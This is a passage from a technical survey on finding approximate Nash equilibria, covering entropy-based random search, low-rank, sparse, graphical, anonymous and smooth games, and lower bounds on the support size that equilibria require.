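4 · 2^(k(n log₂ m − H)).

Their proof again counts the successful lists. A list of length k drawn from the equilibrium has entropy kH, so any set of lists that misses it with probability at most 1/(nk log₂ m) must have at least 2^(kH)/4 members. For sufficiently large k, the set of successful lists meets this condition. It therefore contains at least 2^(kH)/4 of the 2^(kn log₂ m) possible lists, and dividing the first number by the second gives the bound.

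The published theorem requires k to be at least e^(16/ε²), in addition to a condition of the usual logarithmic order. For ε = 0.5 this is about 6 · 10^27, far too long for any list. The convexity argument of the previous section removes this requirement. It bounds the probability of failure by 2mn · e^(−kε²/2), so it is enough that

k ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2mn · nk log₂ m).

The k on the right is inside a logarithm, so it adds little.

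Babichenko and Peretz give an example that separates the two arguments. In equilibrium, player 1 randomises evenly over all m actions, and player 2 plays one special action with probability 1/√m and each of the others with probability 1/(m + √m). For m = 10,000, the special action has probability 0.01, a hundred times the uniform probability, and each of the others has probability 1/10,100.

Player 2's entropy is

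0.01 · log₂ 100 + 0.99 · log₂ 10,100 ≈ 13.2355,

compared with a maximum of log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.2877. Player 1's entropy is already at the maximum, so n log₂ m − H is only about 0.0522. For ε = 0.5, the condition above gives k = 152, and the expected number of tries is at most

4 · 2^(152 · 0.0522) ≈ 980.

An argument based on the largest probability needs only k = 91 but requires c = 100 for player 2, which gives a bound of 2 · 100^91 = 2 · 10^182 tries. The special action appears only once or twice on a typical list, so it hardly affects how many lists succeed, and the entropy reflects this.

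For games with many players, a single direct test can be slow because it reads all N payoffs. Babichenko and Peretz point out that a computer can instead estimate the expected payoffs from random draws from the candidate profile. The number of draws is polynomial in n and m, and the chance of a wrong answer is exponentially small. If n log₂ m − H stays bounded as the game grows, the number of tries is also polynomial in n and m, so the whole search reads only a tiny part of a large payoff table.

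One can run a random search without knowing the equilibrium or its entropy, but cannot then predict how long it will take. Alternating between random candidates and the exhaustive list limits the number of tests to at most twice that of the exhaustive search alone.

Listing supports is fast when the equilibrium probabilities are large, and random search is fast when they are close to 1/m. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou suggest that the difficult games are those with equilibrium probabilities of about 1/log m. The equilibria of these games have supports of about log m actions. There are too many supports of that size to list in polynomial time, and uniform random draws don't find the right one quickly because it contains so few of the m actions.

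## Smaller candidate sets in games with special structure

The bounds on k in the previous sections hold for every game with n players and m actions. If we know more about the payoffs, we can often search a much shorter list of candidates. Some games have approximate equilibria that use fewer actions. In others, the players' strategies stay complicated, but we can list something simpler, such as a player's expected payoffs or the number of players using each strategy.

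### Low-rank payoffs

In a two-player game, let A and B be the payoff matrices of players 1 and 2, each with a row for every action of player 1 and a column for every action of player 2. If player 2 uses the strategy y, the vector Ay lists the expected payoff of each of player 1's actions. This vector is a weighted average of the columns of A, which span a space of dimension r, the rank of A.

Lipton and colleagues show that at any exact equilibrium (x, y), player 2 can replace y with a strategy that uses at most r + 1 actions, and the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs for both players. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in an r-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most r + 1 of those points. Ay is a weighted average of the columns of A that y uses, so there is a strategy y′ that uses at most r + 1 of those columns and satisfies Ay′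 = Ay. Each of player 1's actions earns the same against y′ as against y, so x is still a best reply. Every action in y′ is also used in y and is therefore a best reply to x, so y′ is one too. The same argument with B reduces the number of actions in player 1's strategy.

For example, suppose that each player chooses a nonzero whole number from −50 to 50. If player 1 chooses s and player 2 chooses t, player 2 pays player 1 st/2,500. Both payoff matrices have rank 1. If player 2's numbers average μ, player 1 expects to earn sμ/2,500 by choosing s, so player 1 is willing to randomise only if μ = 0. Any pair of strategies that both average 0 is an equilibrium. Both players might randomise evenly over all 100 numbers, but each could instead play −10 with probability 2/3 and 20 with probability 1/3. Since 0 is excluded, no single number works, so two actions is the minimum and the bound r + 1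 is exact here. Moving these payoffs into [0,1] would add a constant to each, which can raise the rank by one but doesn't change the equilibria, so we can count the rank before the shift.

Trying all pairs of small supports finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time when the rank is fixed. With 100 actions per player and rank 1, each player has 5,050 supports of at most two actions, so there are about 25.5 million pairs to check, each with one linear program. The rank is also small when one player has few actions, no matter how many the other has.

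Low-rank structure also helps when it is only approximate. If every entry of A and B is within ε/2 of the corresponding entry of a rank-r matrix, an exact equilibrium of the approximating game is an ε-equilibrium of the original, because the difference between two actions' payoffs changes by at most ε. The exact theorem does not help with the circular game with 101 actions, since its payoff matrix has rank 101.

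### Payoffs that almost cancel

Zero-sum games can have matrices of full rank, yet linear programming solves them quickly. Barman (2014), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs*, extends this advantage to games in which the two payoffs add up to a constant for most action profiles. On the payoff scale used here, let C = A + B − 1, with the 1 subtracted from every entry, and let s be the largest number of non-zero entries in any column of C. If s is at least 4, Barman's algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in

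m^(O(log s/ε²))

steps. This is polynomial in m when s and ε are fixed. When s = m, it has the same form as the running time of the general search.

To see how the algorithm works, add up what the two players could gain by deviating from (x, y):

max u₁(a, y) + max u₂(x, b) − 1 − x·Cy,

where the maxima run over each player's actions and x·Cy is the expected value of C. This total is never negative, and it is 0 exactly at an equilibrium. The only difficult part is x·Cy, which multiplies one unknown strategy by the other. If we knew the vector u = Cy at some equilibrium, we could replace x·Cy with x·u, require Cy = u, and find an equilibrium by linear programming. An approximation is good enough. If every entry of Cy is within ε/2 of u, then x·Cy is within ε/2 of x·u, because it is an average of those entries. The algorithm therefore goes through a list of vectors u, and for each one it looks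 for strategies x and y with Cy close to u and a total gain, computed with u, of at most ε/2.

The vector Cy is a weighted average of the columns of C. Expressing it exactly might take all m columns, but an approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem shows that far fewer are enough to come close. Suppose we draw k columns at random with the probabilities in y and average them. In each coordinate, the expected squared error is at most 1/k times the expected square of a single drawn entry. Summing these bounds over the coordinates shows that the expected squared distance from Cy is at most γ²/k, where γ is the length of the longest column. Some list of γ²/δ² columns therefore has an average within distance δ of Cy, whatever the number of coordinates. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each coordinate separately would have reintroduced the factor of log m.

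The entries of C lie between −1 and 1, so a column with s non-zero entries has length at most √s. With δ = ε/2, this gives lists of 4s/ε² columns. Barman reduces s to log s by measuring distance with the p-norm,

(Σ |vᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

which depends more on the largest entries as p increases. In this norm, lists of 4pγ²/δ² columns are enough for any p ≥ 2. If p = log₂ s, a column's norm is at most s^(1/p) = 2, and the lists need 64 log₂(s)/ε² places.

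For small s, the simpler bound gives better numbers. With 1,000 actions, ε = 0.5 and s = 1, lists of 16 columns are enough, and there are about 5 · 10^34 of them. The general search had 6 · 10^214 profiles for the same m and ε. Neither search is practical, but lists of 16 columns would still be enough with a million actions.

The lists describe Cy and don't limit the support of y, which the optimisation step chooses. In a zero-sum game, C = 0, so one linear program is enough, even though some zero-sum games have no ε-equilibrium with support size much smaller than log m.

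Finding an approximate equilibrium requires no search when each player's payoffs are sparse separately and the number of actions, m, is large. If each action of either player earns a non-zero payoff against at most s opposing actions, then no action earns more than s/m against an opponent who randomises evenly over all m actions, so uniform play is an s/m-equilibrium. Barman notes that computing an exact equilibrium remains hard in such games.

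Low rank in A + B also helps less with exact equilibria than with approximate ones. For approximate equilibria, Barman cites a polynomial-time method by Alon and colleagues that works for ranks up to order log m. For exact equilibria, *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* reports that polynomial-time algorithms exist when the rank is at most 1, and that the problem is PPAD-complete when the rank is 3 or more. The complexity class PPAD contains the problem of finding an exact equilibrium in a two-player game, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give one for all two-player games.

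### Graphical games

In a graphical game of degree d, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of at most d neighbours. Such a game needs at most n·m^(d+1) payoffs, so we can write it down even for thousands of players. But exhaustive search then takes much longer relative to the size of the input, because the number of candidates is still exponential in n while the input size no longer is.

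Babichenko proves that every graphical game of degree d has a k-uniform ε-equilibrium with

k = 8d(ln n + ln m)/ε².

The later bound of Babichenko and Peretz removes the factor d, so having few neighbours no longer affects the length of the lists. It still helps with rounding, because only d opponents can affect a player's payoff. The rounding proof therefore works with d in place of n − 1, and k ≥ dm/(2ε) is enough for any number of players.

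The search is fast because each player's condition involves only a few strategies. Kearns and colleagues use this when the network of neighbours is a tree. The simplest case is a line of players, each with two actions. Working from one end, the algorithm makes a table for each player V and the next player W. The entry for grid strategies v and w is "yes" if the players up to and including V can all be within ε of a best reply when V uses v and W uses w. To fill in an entry, the algorithm searches only the previous table. It looks for a strategy u of the preceding player such that the entry for u and v is "yes" and v is within ε of a best reply to u and w. At the far end, it picks a strategy that works for the last player, then goes back through the tables to choose everyone else's.

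For 100 players on a line and ε = 0.1, k = 20 is enough, so each player has 21 grid strategies. Each table requires at most 21³ = 9,261 checks, which makes about 900,000 checks in all. An exhaustive search would have to test all 21^100 grid profiles, or about 10^132.

On a general tree with two actions per player, filling in a player's table takes at most (k+1)^(d+1) checks. With d fixed, the running time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε. The tables contain every k-uniform ε-equilibrium, and Kearns and colleagues store payoffs in them so that they can select an equilibrium with a high total payoff. Their exact version replaces the grid with rectangles of mixed strategies, but the number of rectangles can grow exponentially with n.

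The algorithm is still slow when a player has many neighbours, because it tries every combination of their strategies. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) considers payoffs that are sums of terms, each depending on a small group of neighbours. Its algorithm also rounds the running total of these terms to a grid, so it can add the groups one at a time.

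For networks with loops, Kearns and colleagues merge players into groups until the network becomes a tree. The running time is exponential in the size of the largest group. Ortiz gives a similar result in which the exponent of the running time contains the hypertree width, a measure of how far the network is from a tree. Limiting the number of neighbours does not by itself make the problem easy. Deng and colleagues cite a theorem of Rubinstein that, for some small fixed ε, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

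### Anonymous games

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on which ones do. Commuters choosing between routes are a typical example. Players may have different payoffs for the same action and counts. With 100 players and two actions, describing the game takes only 20,000 payoffs, since each player has two possible actions and the number of others choosing the first action ranges from 0 to 99.

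The average number of opponents who choose an action does not determine a player's expected payoff. In *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, Liu (2026) compares two pairs of opponents. In the first pair, each opponent chooses the action with probability 1/2, while in the second, one always chooses it and the other never does. Both pairs have an average of 1, but if a player receives 1 when both opponents choose the action and 0 otherwise, the expected payoff is 1/4 against the first pair and 0 against the second.

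A player's expected payoff from each strategy depends only on how many opponents use each mixed strategy. If everyone plays a grid strategy, we therefore need to list only the possible divisions of the players, meaning how many of the n players use each grid point. With 100 players and 21 grid points, there are C(120, 20), or about 3 · 10^22, divisions instead of 10^132 profiles. For each division, we can work out whether a given grid point would be nearly a best reply for a given player. A matching algorithm then checks whether the players can be assigned to the grid points in those numbers so that nobody can gain much by deviating.

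With a fixed number of grid points, the number of divisions is polynomial in n. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that, for fixed m and ε, a grid whose size doesn't depend on n is fine enough, because careful rounding barely changes the distribution of the counts. This gave the first polynomial-time method for every fixed ε. Later algorithms list approximate distributions of counts directly. According to *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart, 2017), the best of them runs in time polynomial in n and quasi-polynomial in 1/ε for fixed m.

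Cheng and colleagues achieve an error of n^(−a) in polynomial time for every fixed a < 1. They modify the game so that each player, with probability ε, plays a randomly drawn action other than the one they chose. An exact equilibrium of the modified game is an ε-equilibrium of the original, since no player loses more than ε from this change. Every player uses every action with probability at least ε/(m − 1), so the counts vary a good deal. This makes their distribution smooth enough that a fixed number of its moments (averages of powers of the players' probabilities) almost completely determine it, so the number of distributions to search is polynomial in n.

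Their other algorithm uses only m candidate strategies per player. In each strategy, the player chooses one main action with probability 1 − δ and otherwise picks at random among the rest. For fixed m, the algorithm achieves an error of order n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, in about n^(m+1) steps.

The limit of n^(−1) seems to be real. Cheng and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with error n^(−a) for any fixed a > 1 would lead to one that is polynomial in both n and 1/ε. Liu's 2026 result rules this out, on the assumption that the hardest problems in PPAD take nearly exponential time. With three actions, an error of 1/n already requires

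n^((log n)^(1−o(1)))

steps, where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. Known algorithms achieve this error in quasi-polynomial time, so the gap between the two is small. With two actions, Liu proves that the problem is PPAD-complete at the much smaller error 2^(−n^c), for every fixed rational c > 0.

### Smooth equilibria

*Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) limits the deviations rather than the payoffs. For σ between 1/m and 1, a σ-smooth strategy gives none of the m actions a probability above 1/(σm). With 1,000 actions and σ = 0.1, the cap is 0.01, so a smooth strategy must use at least 100 actions. In an ε-approximate σ-smooth equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching to a σ-smooth strategy. If σ = 1/m, the cap is 1 and the definition is that of an ordinary ε-equilibrium.

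The length of the lists now depends on σ and not on m. In the earlier proofs, m entered because any one of a player's m actions might look too good against the sampled lists. A smooth deviation spreads over many actions, so one inaccurate payoff hardly affects it. Let D(a) be the sampled payoff of action a minus its true payoff, and let z be any σ-smooth strategy. Since the exponential function is convex and z(a) is at most 1/(σm), for every λ > 0

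e^(λ · Σ z(a)D(a)) ≤ Σ z(a)e^(λD(a)) ≤ (1/σ) · (1/m) · Σ e^(λD(a)).

The right-hand side is 1/σ times an average over the m actions, and it is the same for every z. By the convexity argument for many players, each e^(λD(a)) has an expected value of at most e^(λ²/(8k)). Markov's inequality with λ = 2kε then shows that the chance of any smooth deviation looking better than it really is by ε/2 or more is at most

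(1/σ) · e^(−kε²/2).

We draw the lists from an exact Nash equilibrium. Each player's own payoff falls by ε/2 or more with probability at most e^(−kε²/2), so it is enough that

k > 2 ln(n(1 + 1/σ))/ε².

For two players, with σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this gives k = 25 regardless of the number of actions. The published bound of Daskalakis and colleagues, a constant times n ln(8n/σ)/ε², has an extra factor of n but does not depend on m either.

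If n, ε and σ are fixed, the search over k-uniform profiles takes polynomial time in m. Daskalakis and colleagues also give a randomised algorithm whose running time does not depend on m. There is always a smooth equilibrium in which the players' strategies are smooth, meaning that they give no action more than 1/σ times its probability under uniform play. A random sample of actions, whose size doesn't depend on m, therefore probably contains the actions needed for a k-uniform approximate smooth equilibrium. The algorithm searches only profiles that use the sampled actions, and tests each one by using another random sample to estimate the best smooth deviation.

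The guarantee is weaker, though. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, σ = 0.1, and a player earns 0 but could earn 1 from one particular action. The player's possible gain may count as only 0.01, because a smooth deviation can use that action only 1% of the time. Lowering σ to account for such cases makes the problem hard again. Daskalakis and colleagues show that solving two-player games requires quasi-polynomial time for some fixed ε when σ falls like a power of 1/m, under the same assumption about PPAD as Liu's.

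### Random games

Random payoffs can also produce an equilibrium with a small support. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* studies two-player games with m strategies per player, where each payoff is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its algorithm searches small supports and runs Lemke–Howson if that search fails. When p is close to c·m^(−a) for fixed c > 0 and a > 0, the algorithm takes expected polynomial time if a is neither 1/2 nor 1. At those two values of a, the result covers only some values of c.

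The easiest case is p ≥ 0.977/√m, or about 0.031 for m = 1,000. If both players win at some pair of actions, neither can do better, so that pair is an equilibrium. The probability that no such pair exists is

(1 − p²)^(m²) ≤ e^(−p²m²).

Lemke–Howson takes at most on the order of 2.598^m steps. For these values of p, the probability of needing it is at most 2.598^(−m), so it adds only a constant to the expected number of steps, apart from polynomial factors.

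For most smaller p, the algorithm looks for cycles in the graph that has an arrow from each action to every opposing action that wins against it. If a cycle contains ℓ actions of each player, with no other arrows between them, and both players randomise evenly over their actions on the cycle, then each of these actions wins with probability 1/ℓ. An action off the cycle does better only if it wins against at least two of the opponent's ℓ actions. If none does, the cycle gives an exact equilibrium with supports of size ℓ. In part of the range, ℓ = 2 is enough.

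The results for cycles apply in the limit of very large m. For example, the main proof for long cycles requires p between (ln m)^9/m and about 0.26·m^(−2/3), and no such p exists until m is about 10^59. For payoffs drawn from a normal or uniform distribution, Bárány, Vempala and Vetta had shown that most large games have an equilibrium with two actions per player. The exceptions may each require an exponential search, and in their analysis they are too common for the expected running time to be bounded by a polynomial.

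### From linear payoffs to polynomials

In all these games, a player's expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but other quantities can be nonlinear. For instance, the probability that two independent draws from a strategy x give the same action is Σ x(a)², which has degree 2. *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2018) proves a general sampling theorem for systems of polynomial inequalities over bounded convex sets. If such a system has an exact solution, it also has a k-uniform approximate solution, where k depends on the number of inequalities and on the degree, number of terms and coefficients of the polynomials.

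The 2026 theorem of Bernasconi and colleagues requires only a fixed degree and a bounded range. It also allows restrictions on the permitted strategies. For f polynomials and any convex set of permitted strategies described by linear inequalities, there is a finite list of

m^(O(log(mf)/ε²))

permitted strategies such that every permitted strategy has the same f values, to within ε, as one on the list. They call such a list a cover. The polynomials must have a bounded range over all mixed strategies, including those that are not permitted.

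Bernasconi and colleagues use each grid strategy x̃ as a target, because the grid may contain no permitted strategies. For example, no grid strategy satisfies a rule that the first action must have probability 1/√2. When the functions are linear, they use a linear program to find a permitted strategy whose f values are all within ε/2 of those at x̃, if one exists, and add it to the list. For any permitted x, some grid strategy x̃ has f values within ε/2 of those at x. The program for that x̃ has a solution, since x is one, and any solution it returns has f values within ε of those at x.

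For a polynomial g of degree 2, the condition that g(x) is close to g(x̃) is not linear. But g can be written as

g(x) = Σ x(a)·h_a(x),

where each h_a is linear. In the example of two matching draws, h_a(x) is simply x(a). The program then requires every h_a(x) to be close to h_a(x̃), and Σ x(a)·h_a(x̃) to be close to g(x̃). Both conditions are linear in x, and together they keep g(x) close to g(x̃). For higher degrees, the same step reduces the degree by one each time. Each step adds m functions for every polynomial, which is why log(mf) replaces log f.

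The theorem applies to games in which a player's payoff is a polynomial in their own probabilities. In these games, a best response may be hard to find even when the opponents' strategies are known, so researchers often look for a local equilibrium, where no small change of strategy improves a player's payoff to first order. For a player with m actions, this condition consists of m polynomial inequalities, one for each action the player might shift probability towards. For payoffs of fixed degree and bounded range, searching a cover finds an approximate local equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time.

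## How much support games with few players require

Low rank, sparsity and similar properties can shorten the lists a search has to consider. In two-player games without such structure, the logarithm in the sampling bound is unavoidable. For every ε below 1/2, there are games with m actions per player in which every ε-equilibrium requires at least one player to use on the order of log m actions. When ε is 1/2, two actions per player are always enough.

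### Hiding and searching

Althöfer proved in 1994 that supports have to grow like log m when ε is below 1/4. A simple game shows why. A hider chooses one of ℓ places, where ℓ is even, and a searcher chooses half of the places and searches them all. The searcher gets 1 for finding the hider, and otherwise the hider gets 1. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou trace this kind of game to Althöfer's paper.

A hider who picks a place uniformly at random escapes half the time, whatever the searcher does. If the hider uses at most ℓ/2 places, the searcher can cover them all in one search and win for certain. In an ε-equilibrium, the searcher's expected payoff must then be at least 1 − ε, which leaves the hider with at most ε. But the hider could get 1/2 by choosing uniformly, so 1/2 − ε ≤ ε, and ε is at least 1/4. If ε is less than 1/4, the hider must therefore use more than ℓ/2 places.

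The searcher has m = C(ℓ, ℓ/2) actions. This is less than 2^ℓ, so the hider's support must exceed (log₂ m)/2. To give the hider m actions too, we can add places where the searcher always wins. With ℓ = 12, each player has 924 actions and the hider needs at least seven in its support.

The searcher needs only two actions in this game. It can search any half of the places with probability 1/2 and the other half with probability 1/2. The game also has a 1/3-equilibrium with very small supports. The hider always uses the same place, and the searcher searches the half containing it with probability 2/3 and the other half with probability 1/3. Either player can gain exactly 1/3 by changing strategy. A lower bound for errors between 1/4 and 1/2 therefore needs a different game.

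### Random winners

*Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players* (Briest, Goldberg and Röglin, 2008) credits a 2007 paper by Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi with the approach of tossing a fair coin for each of the m² action profiles to decide which player gets 1 and which gets 0.

Fix a set of t actions of one player. A given opposing action beats all of them with probability 2^(−t), so the chance that none of the m opposing actions does so is (1 − 2^(−t))^m. There are C(m, t) such sets for each player. The expected number of sets that no single action beats is therefore

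2 · C(m, t) · (1 − 2^(−t))^m.

For m = 1,000 and t = 5, this is about 0.27. Since it is below 1, some outcome of the coin flips leaves no such set. In the resulting game, for any five actions of either player, the opponent has a single action that beats all five.

For larger games, let t be log₂ m − 2 log₂ log₂ m, rounded down. Then the last factor is at most e^(−m/2^t), which is at most e^(−(log₂ m)²). Since C(m, t) is less than 2^((log₂ m)²), the product tends to 0 as m grows, so suitable games exist for t close to log₂ m.

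Suppose that both players use at most t actions. Their payoffs add up to 1, so one of them expects 1/2 or less. That player can earn 1 by switching to an action that beats every action the opponent uses. The gain is at least 1/2, so the profile is not an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/2.

The table compares this requirement with the sampling bound k > 2 ln(2m)/ε² at ε = 0.49.

| Actions per player | Some game needs a support of at least | Sampling guarantees a list of |
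|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 64 |
| 1,000,000 | 13 | 121 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 22 | 179 |

The requirement applies to at least one player, and to both if ε is a constant below 1/4 and m is large, by the argument about the hider. If a player has a small support, the opponent has a reply worth 1, so the player can expect at most ε. But in a large random game uniform play guarantees either player almost 1/2, so the player could gain more than ε by switching to it.

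### Why the threshold is one half

Althöfer's theorem had ruled out small supports for errors below 1/4, but the smallest error known to be achievable with small supports was 3/4. *A Note on Approximate Nash Equilibria*, by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, reduced this to 1/2 with the construction described earlier, in which player 2 plays the best reply b to an arbitrary action a, and player 1 mixes evenly between a and the best reply c to b.

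The random game shows that no construction with bounded supports can guarantee an error below 1/2, and how this construction's error reaches 1/2. If every pair of actions loses to some opposing action, then b beats a and c beats b, so each player expects 1/2. Player 1 could gain 1/2 by always playing c, and player 2 could gain 1/2 by switching to an action that beats both a and c.

Two actions are therefore enough at ε = 1/2, but for any smaller ε no fixed number is enough for all games. Polynomial-time algorithms that achieve smaller errors must produce strategies with larger supports in some games.

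### The cost of a smaller error

The counting argument with random winners gives the same bound for every ε below 1/2, but the sampling bound grows like 1/ε². Klein and Young, in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, prove that this growth is necessary too. They use random zero-sum games in which each payoff is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With high probability, every strategy whose guaranteed payoff is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible must use on the order of

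log m/(pε²)

actions. The theorem covers errors below 0.1 that are not too small compared with m. For constant p, ε must be larger than about m^(−1/4).

When p is constant, the value of the game is also roughly constant, so a multiplicative error is equivalent to an additive error of the same order. At an ε-equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player's strategy guarantees a payoff within 2ε of the value. The lower bound therefore applies to ε-equilibria, and within this range it matches Lipton and Young's sampling bound up to a constant factor.

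To see where 1/ε² comes from, suppose that Min uses only 100 actions, Max has a million, and a fair coin toss decides each payoff. Each of Max's actions wins against 50 of Min's 100 on average, but has about a 2.8% chance of winning against at least 60, so roughly 28,000 of them do.

Min could guard against any one lucky action by putting more weight on the actions that beat it, but Max can prevent this by randomising evenly over all the lucky actions. Their wins are spread almost evenly over Min's 100 actions, so Max wins about 60% of the time against each one, and no choice of weights helps Min much. If Min used all million actions, the luck would average out and the payoff would stay close to 1/2.

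An average of s coin tosses exceeds its expected value by ε with probability roughly e^(−cε²s), for some constant c. If s is a small enough multiple of log m/ε², this probability is large enough for many of Max's m actions to have averages this high. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability, while this argument uses a nearly matching lower bound. Klein and Young show that for large m the argument works for every set of s actions at once.

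With the published constants, the bound is below one action for a game with a million actions per player, for every ε that the theorem allows. The bound describes how the required support grows but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size in any game that someone could write down.

Klein and Young were interested in what the result implies for algorithms. Many methods for zero-sum games and related linear programs build a strategy step by step, adding at most one action each time. On these random games, such a method needs at least one step for each action in the support. Improving on log m/ε² steps therefore requires a different kind of step, such as optimising a quadratic function.

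### More than two players

In n-player games, 1 − 1/n is the smallest approximation error that bounded supports can guarantee. Briest and colleagues prove both the upper and lower bounds, and Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha found the result independently.

The upper half extends the construction for two players. With three players, it works as follows:

- Player 1 puts probability 2/3 on any action, and player 2 puts probability 1/2 on any action. Call these their starting actions.
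- Player 3 plays a best reply to the two starting actions.
- Player 2 puts the remaining 1/2 on a best reply to player 1's starting action and player 3's action.
- Player 1 puts the remaining 1/3 on a best reply to the strategies of the other two.

With probability 1/3, each player is in a situation where deviating gives no expected gain. For player 1, this is the probability of playing the best reply. For player 2, it is the probability of playing the best reply while player 1 plays the starting action, (1/2) · (2/3). For player 3, it is the probability that both other players play their starting actions, (2/3) · (1/2). In all other situations a player can gain at most 1, so each player's expected gain is at most 2/3. With n players, player i puts probability 1/(n + 1 − i) on a best reply, and the same calculation gives a bound of 1 − 1/n.

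For the other half, draw one winner at random from the n players for each action profile, and give 1 to the winner and 0 to everyone else. At any mixed profile, somebody expects at most 1/n. If the supports have t actions in total, that player's opponents can produce fewer than t^(n−1) combinations. A given action wins against all of these with probability at least n^(−t^(n−1)), so when m is large enough, some action does. The player can then gain at least 1 − 1/n. By this count, errors below 1 − 1/n require a support of order

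(log m)^(1/(n−1)).

This bound is again log m for two players, but for three it is only √(log m), well below the sampling bound. When ε is less than 1/2, we can recover the full log m by taking a random two-player game and adding players whose actions affect nobody. The weaker bound matters only for errors between 1/2 and 1 − 1/n. None of these results shows whether the support must also grow with n.

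### Well-supported equilibria

The two-action construction does not work for well-supported equilibria, because player 1 plays the arbitrary action a with probability 1/2, and a may earn 0 when c earns 1. The logarithmic lower bound still applies below 1/2, since every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium. The remaining question is whether small supports are enough for larger errors.

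Anbalagan, Norin and colleagues (2013) show in *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* that, for any ε below 2/3, some games with payoffs of 0 and 1 require supports of order (log m)^(1/3) in every ε-well-supported equilibrium. Supports of constant size are therefore not enough for all games.

The game starts with N teams and a coin toss for each pair to decide which team beats the other. The row player picks one team, and the column player picks a set of k teams. The column player gets 1 if the set contains the row player's team. The row player gets 1 if their team beats every team in the set. Otherwise, both get 0.

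Against any k teams, the column player can win for certain by choosing those teams. Any k sets contain at most k² teams in total, and a given outside team beats all of these with probability at least 2^(−k²). If N is sufficiently large compared with 2^(k²), some team therefore beats them all. The column player has m = C(N, k) actions, so log m is of order k · log N, or k³, which is where the cube root comes from.

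The case k = 2 is the easiest to follow. With 312 teams and 48,516 pairs of teams, the coins can fall so that, for any two pairs, some team beats every team in both. Suppose each player uses at most two actions and the profile is well supported with an error below 1. Each player has a reply that earns 1, so every action in use must earn more than 0, which means it must win against at least one of the opponent's actions in use.

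Starting from any action in use, we can repeatedly move to an opposing action in use that the current one wins against. At most four actions are in use, so we must eventually go round a loop of two or four. A loop of two would need a team that is in a set and also beats every team in it, including itself. A loop of four would need teams w and z and sets X and Y such that w is in X, z beats all of X, z is in Y, and w beats all of Y. Then z and w would beat each other, which is impossible. Therefore, no profile of this game with at most two actions per player is well supported with any error below 1.

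For larger k, the loop may be longer, so the proof needs a further argument. If ε is below 2/3, every action in use must win against more than a third of the opponent's probability. Anbalagan and colleagues prove that this forces a loop of four. The method does not extend to exactly one third, because six actions, three for each player, can form a loop of six in which each wins exactly a third of the time.

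Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou had hoped that three actions per player would be enough for an error of 2/3 in all games with payoffs of 0 and 1. They reduced the problem to directed graphs, which are networks of points joined by one-way arrows. An arrow from one point to another means that the first beats the second. Either of two structures gives a well-supported equilibrium with an error of at most 1 − 1/k:

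- **A loop of k points.** If both players randomise evenly over it, every action in use wins at least 1/k of the time.
- **A set of k points that no single point beats.** Against an opponent who randomises evenly over this set, no action earns more than 1 − 1/k, so no action can be further than that from the best reply.

They conjectured that every directed graph has a loop or an unbeaten set of bounded size, and thought three points might always be enough. This would also have given an error of 5/6 for general payoffs, because we can round each payoff to 0 or 1 with some loss of accuracy.

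*Large Supports are Required for Well-Supported Nash Equilibria* (Anbalagan, Huang and colleagues, 2015) disproved the conjecture. For every k and every ε below 1, the paper constructs a game with payoffs of 0 and 1 in which every well-supported ε-equilibrium needs a support of more than k actions. The construction uses a directed graph that has no short cycles and in which, for every small set of points, some single point beats all of them.

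The points of the graph are the numbers 0 to q − 1, which we add and subtract as on a clock with q hours. The number x beats z if x − z belongs to a chosen set Y. This set needs two properties:

- Every number on the clock is a difference between two members of Y.
- No k members of Y, with repeats allowed, add up to 0.

For q = 7 and k = 2, the set {1, 2, 4} has both properties. The first property means that for any numbers z₁ and z₂, some number beats both. Y contains y₁ and y₂ with y₁ − y₂ = z₁ − z₂, so the number z₁ + y₂ = z₂ + y₁ beats both. In the example, 2 beats both 0 and 1.

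The second property rules out loops. Going round a loop of s points gives s members of Y that add up to 0, and repeating the loop gives a sum of 0 with any multiple of s members. So if k is a multiple of every length we want to exclude, there are no loops of those lengths. The set {1, 2, 4} excludes loops of two points but not of three, since 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Haight proved in 1973 that a suitable Y exists for every k, on a large enough clock.

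To extend this from pairs to sets of r points, a new graph is defined in which x beats z whenever a path of at most r − 1 arrows leads from x to z in the original graph. In the original graph, one point beats the first two members of the set, another beats that point and the third member, and so on, so the last point beats every member in the new graph. The new arrows shorten the loops by a factor of at most r − 1, so the construction starts with a graph whose loops are long enough. The theorem shows that the required support is unbounded, but gives no growth rate in m when ε is between 2/3 and 1.

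### How many candidates an oblivious search needs

A game that requires a large support does not necessarily require a long search, because the support bounds allow a short list of strategies that each use every action. An oblivious algorithm chooses its candidates without using the payoffs. To prove a lower bound on how many it must test, we need many games that have no approximate equilibria in common.

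Daskalakis and Papadimitriou build such a family from the hiding game. The hider now has m actions, but only ℓ of them, forming a set S, are real hiding places. The searcher also has m actions, one for each subset of S of size ℓ/2, so m = C(ℓ, ℓ/2). On the payoff scale used here, the hider gets 1 for escaping, 1/2 for being found, and 0 for choosing an action outside S. The searcher gets 1/2 if the hider escapes and 1 otherwise.

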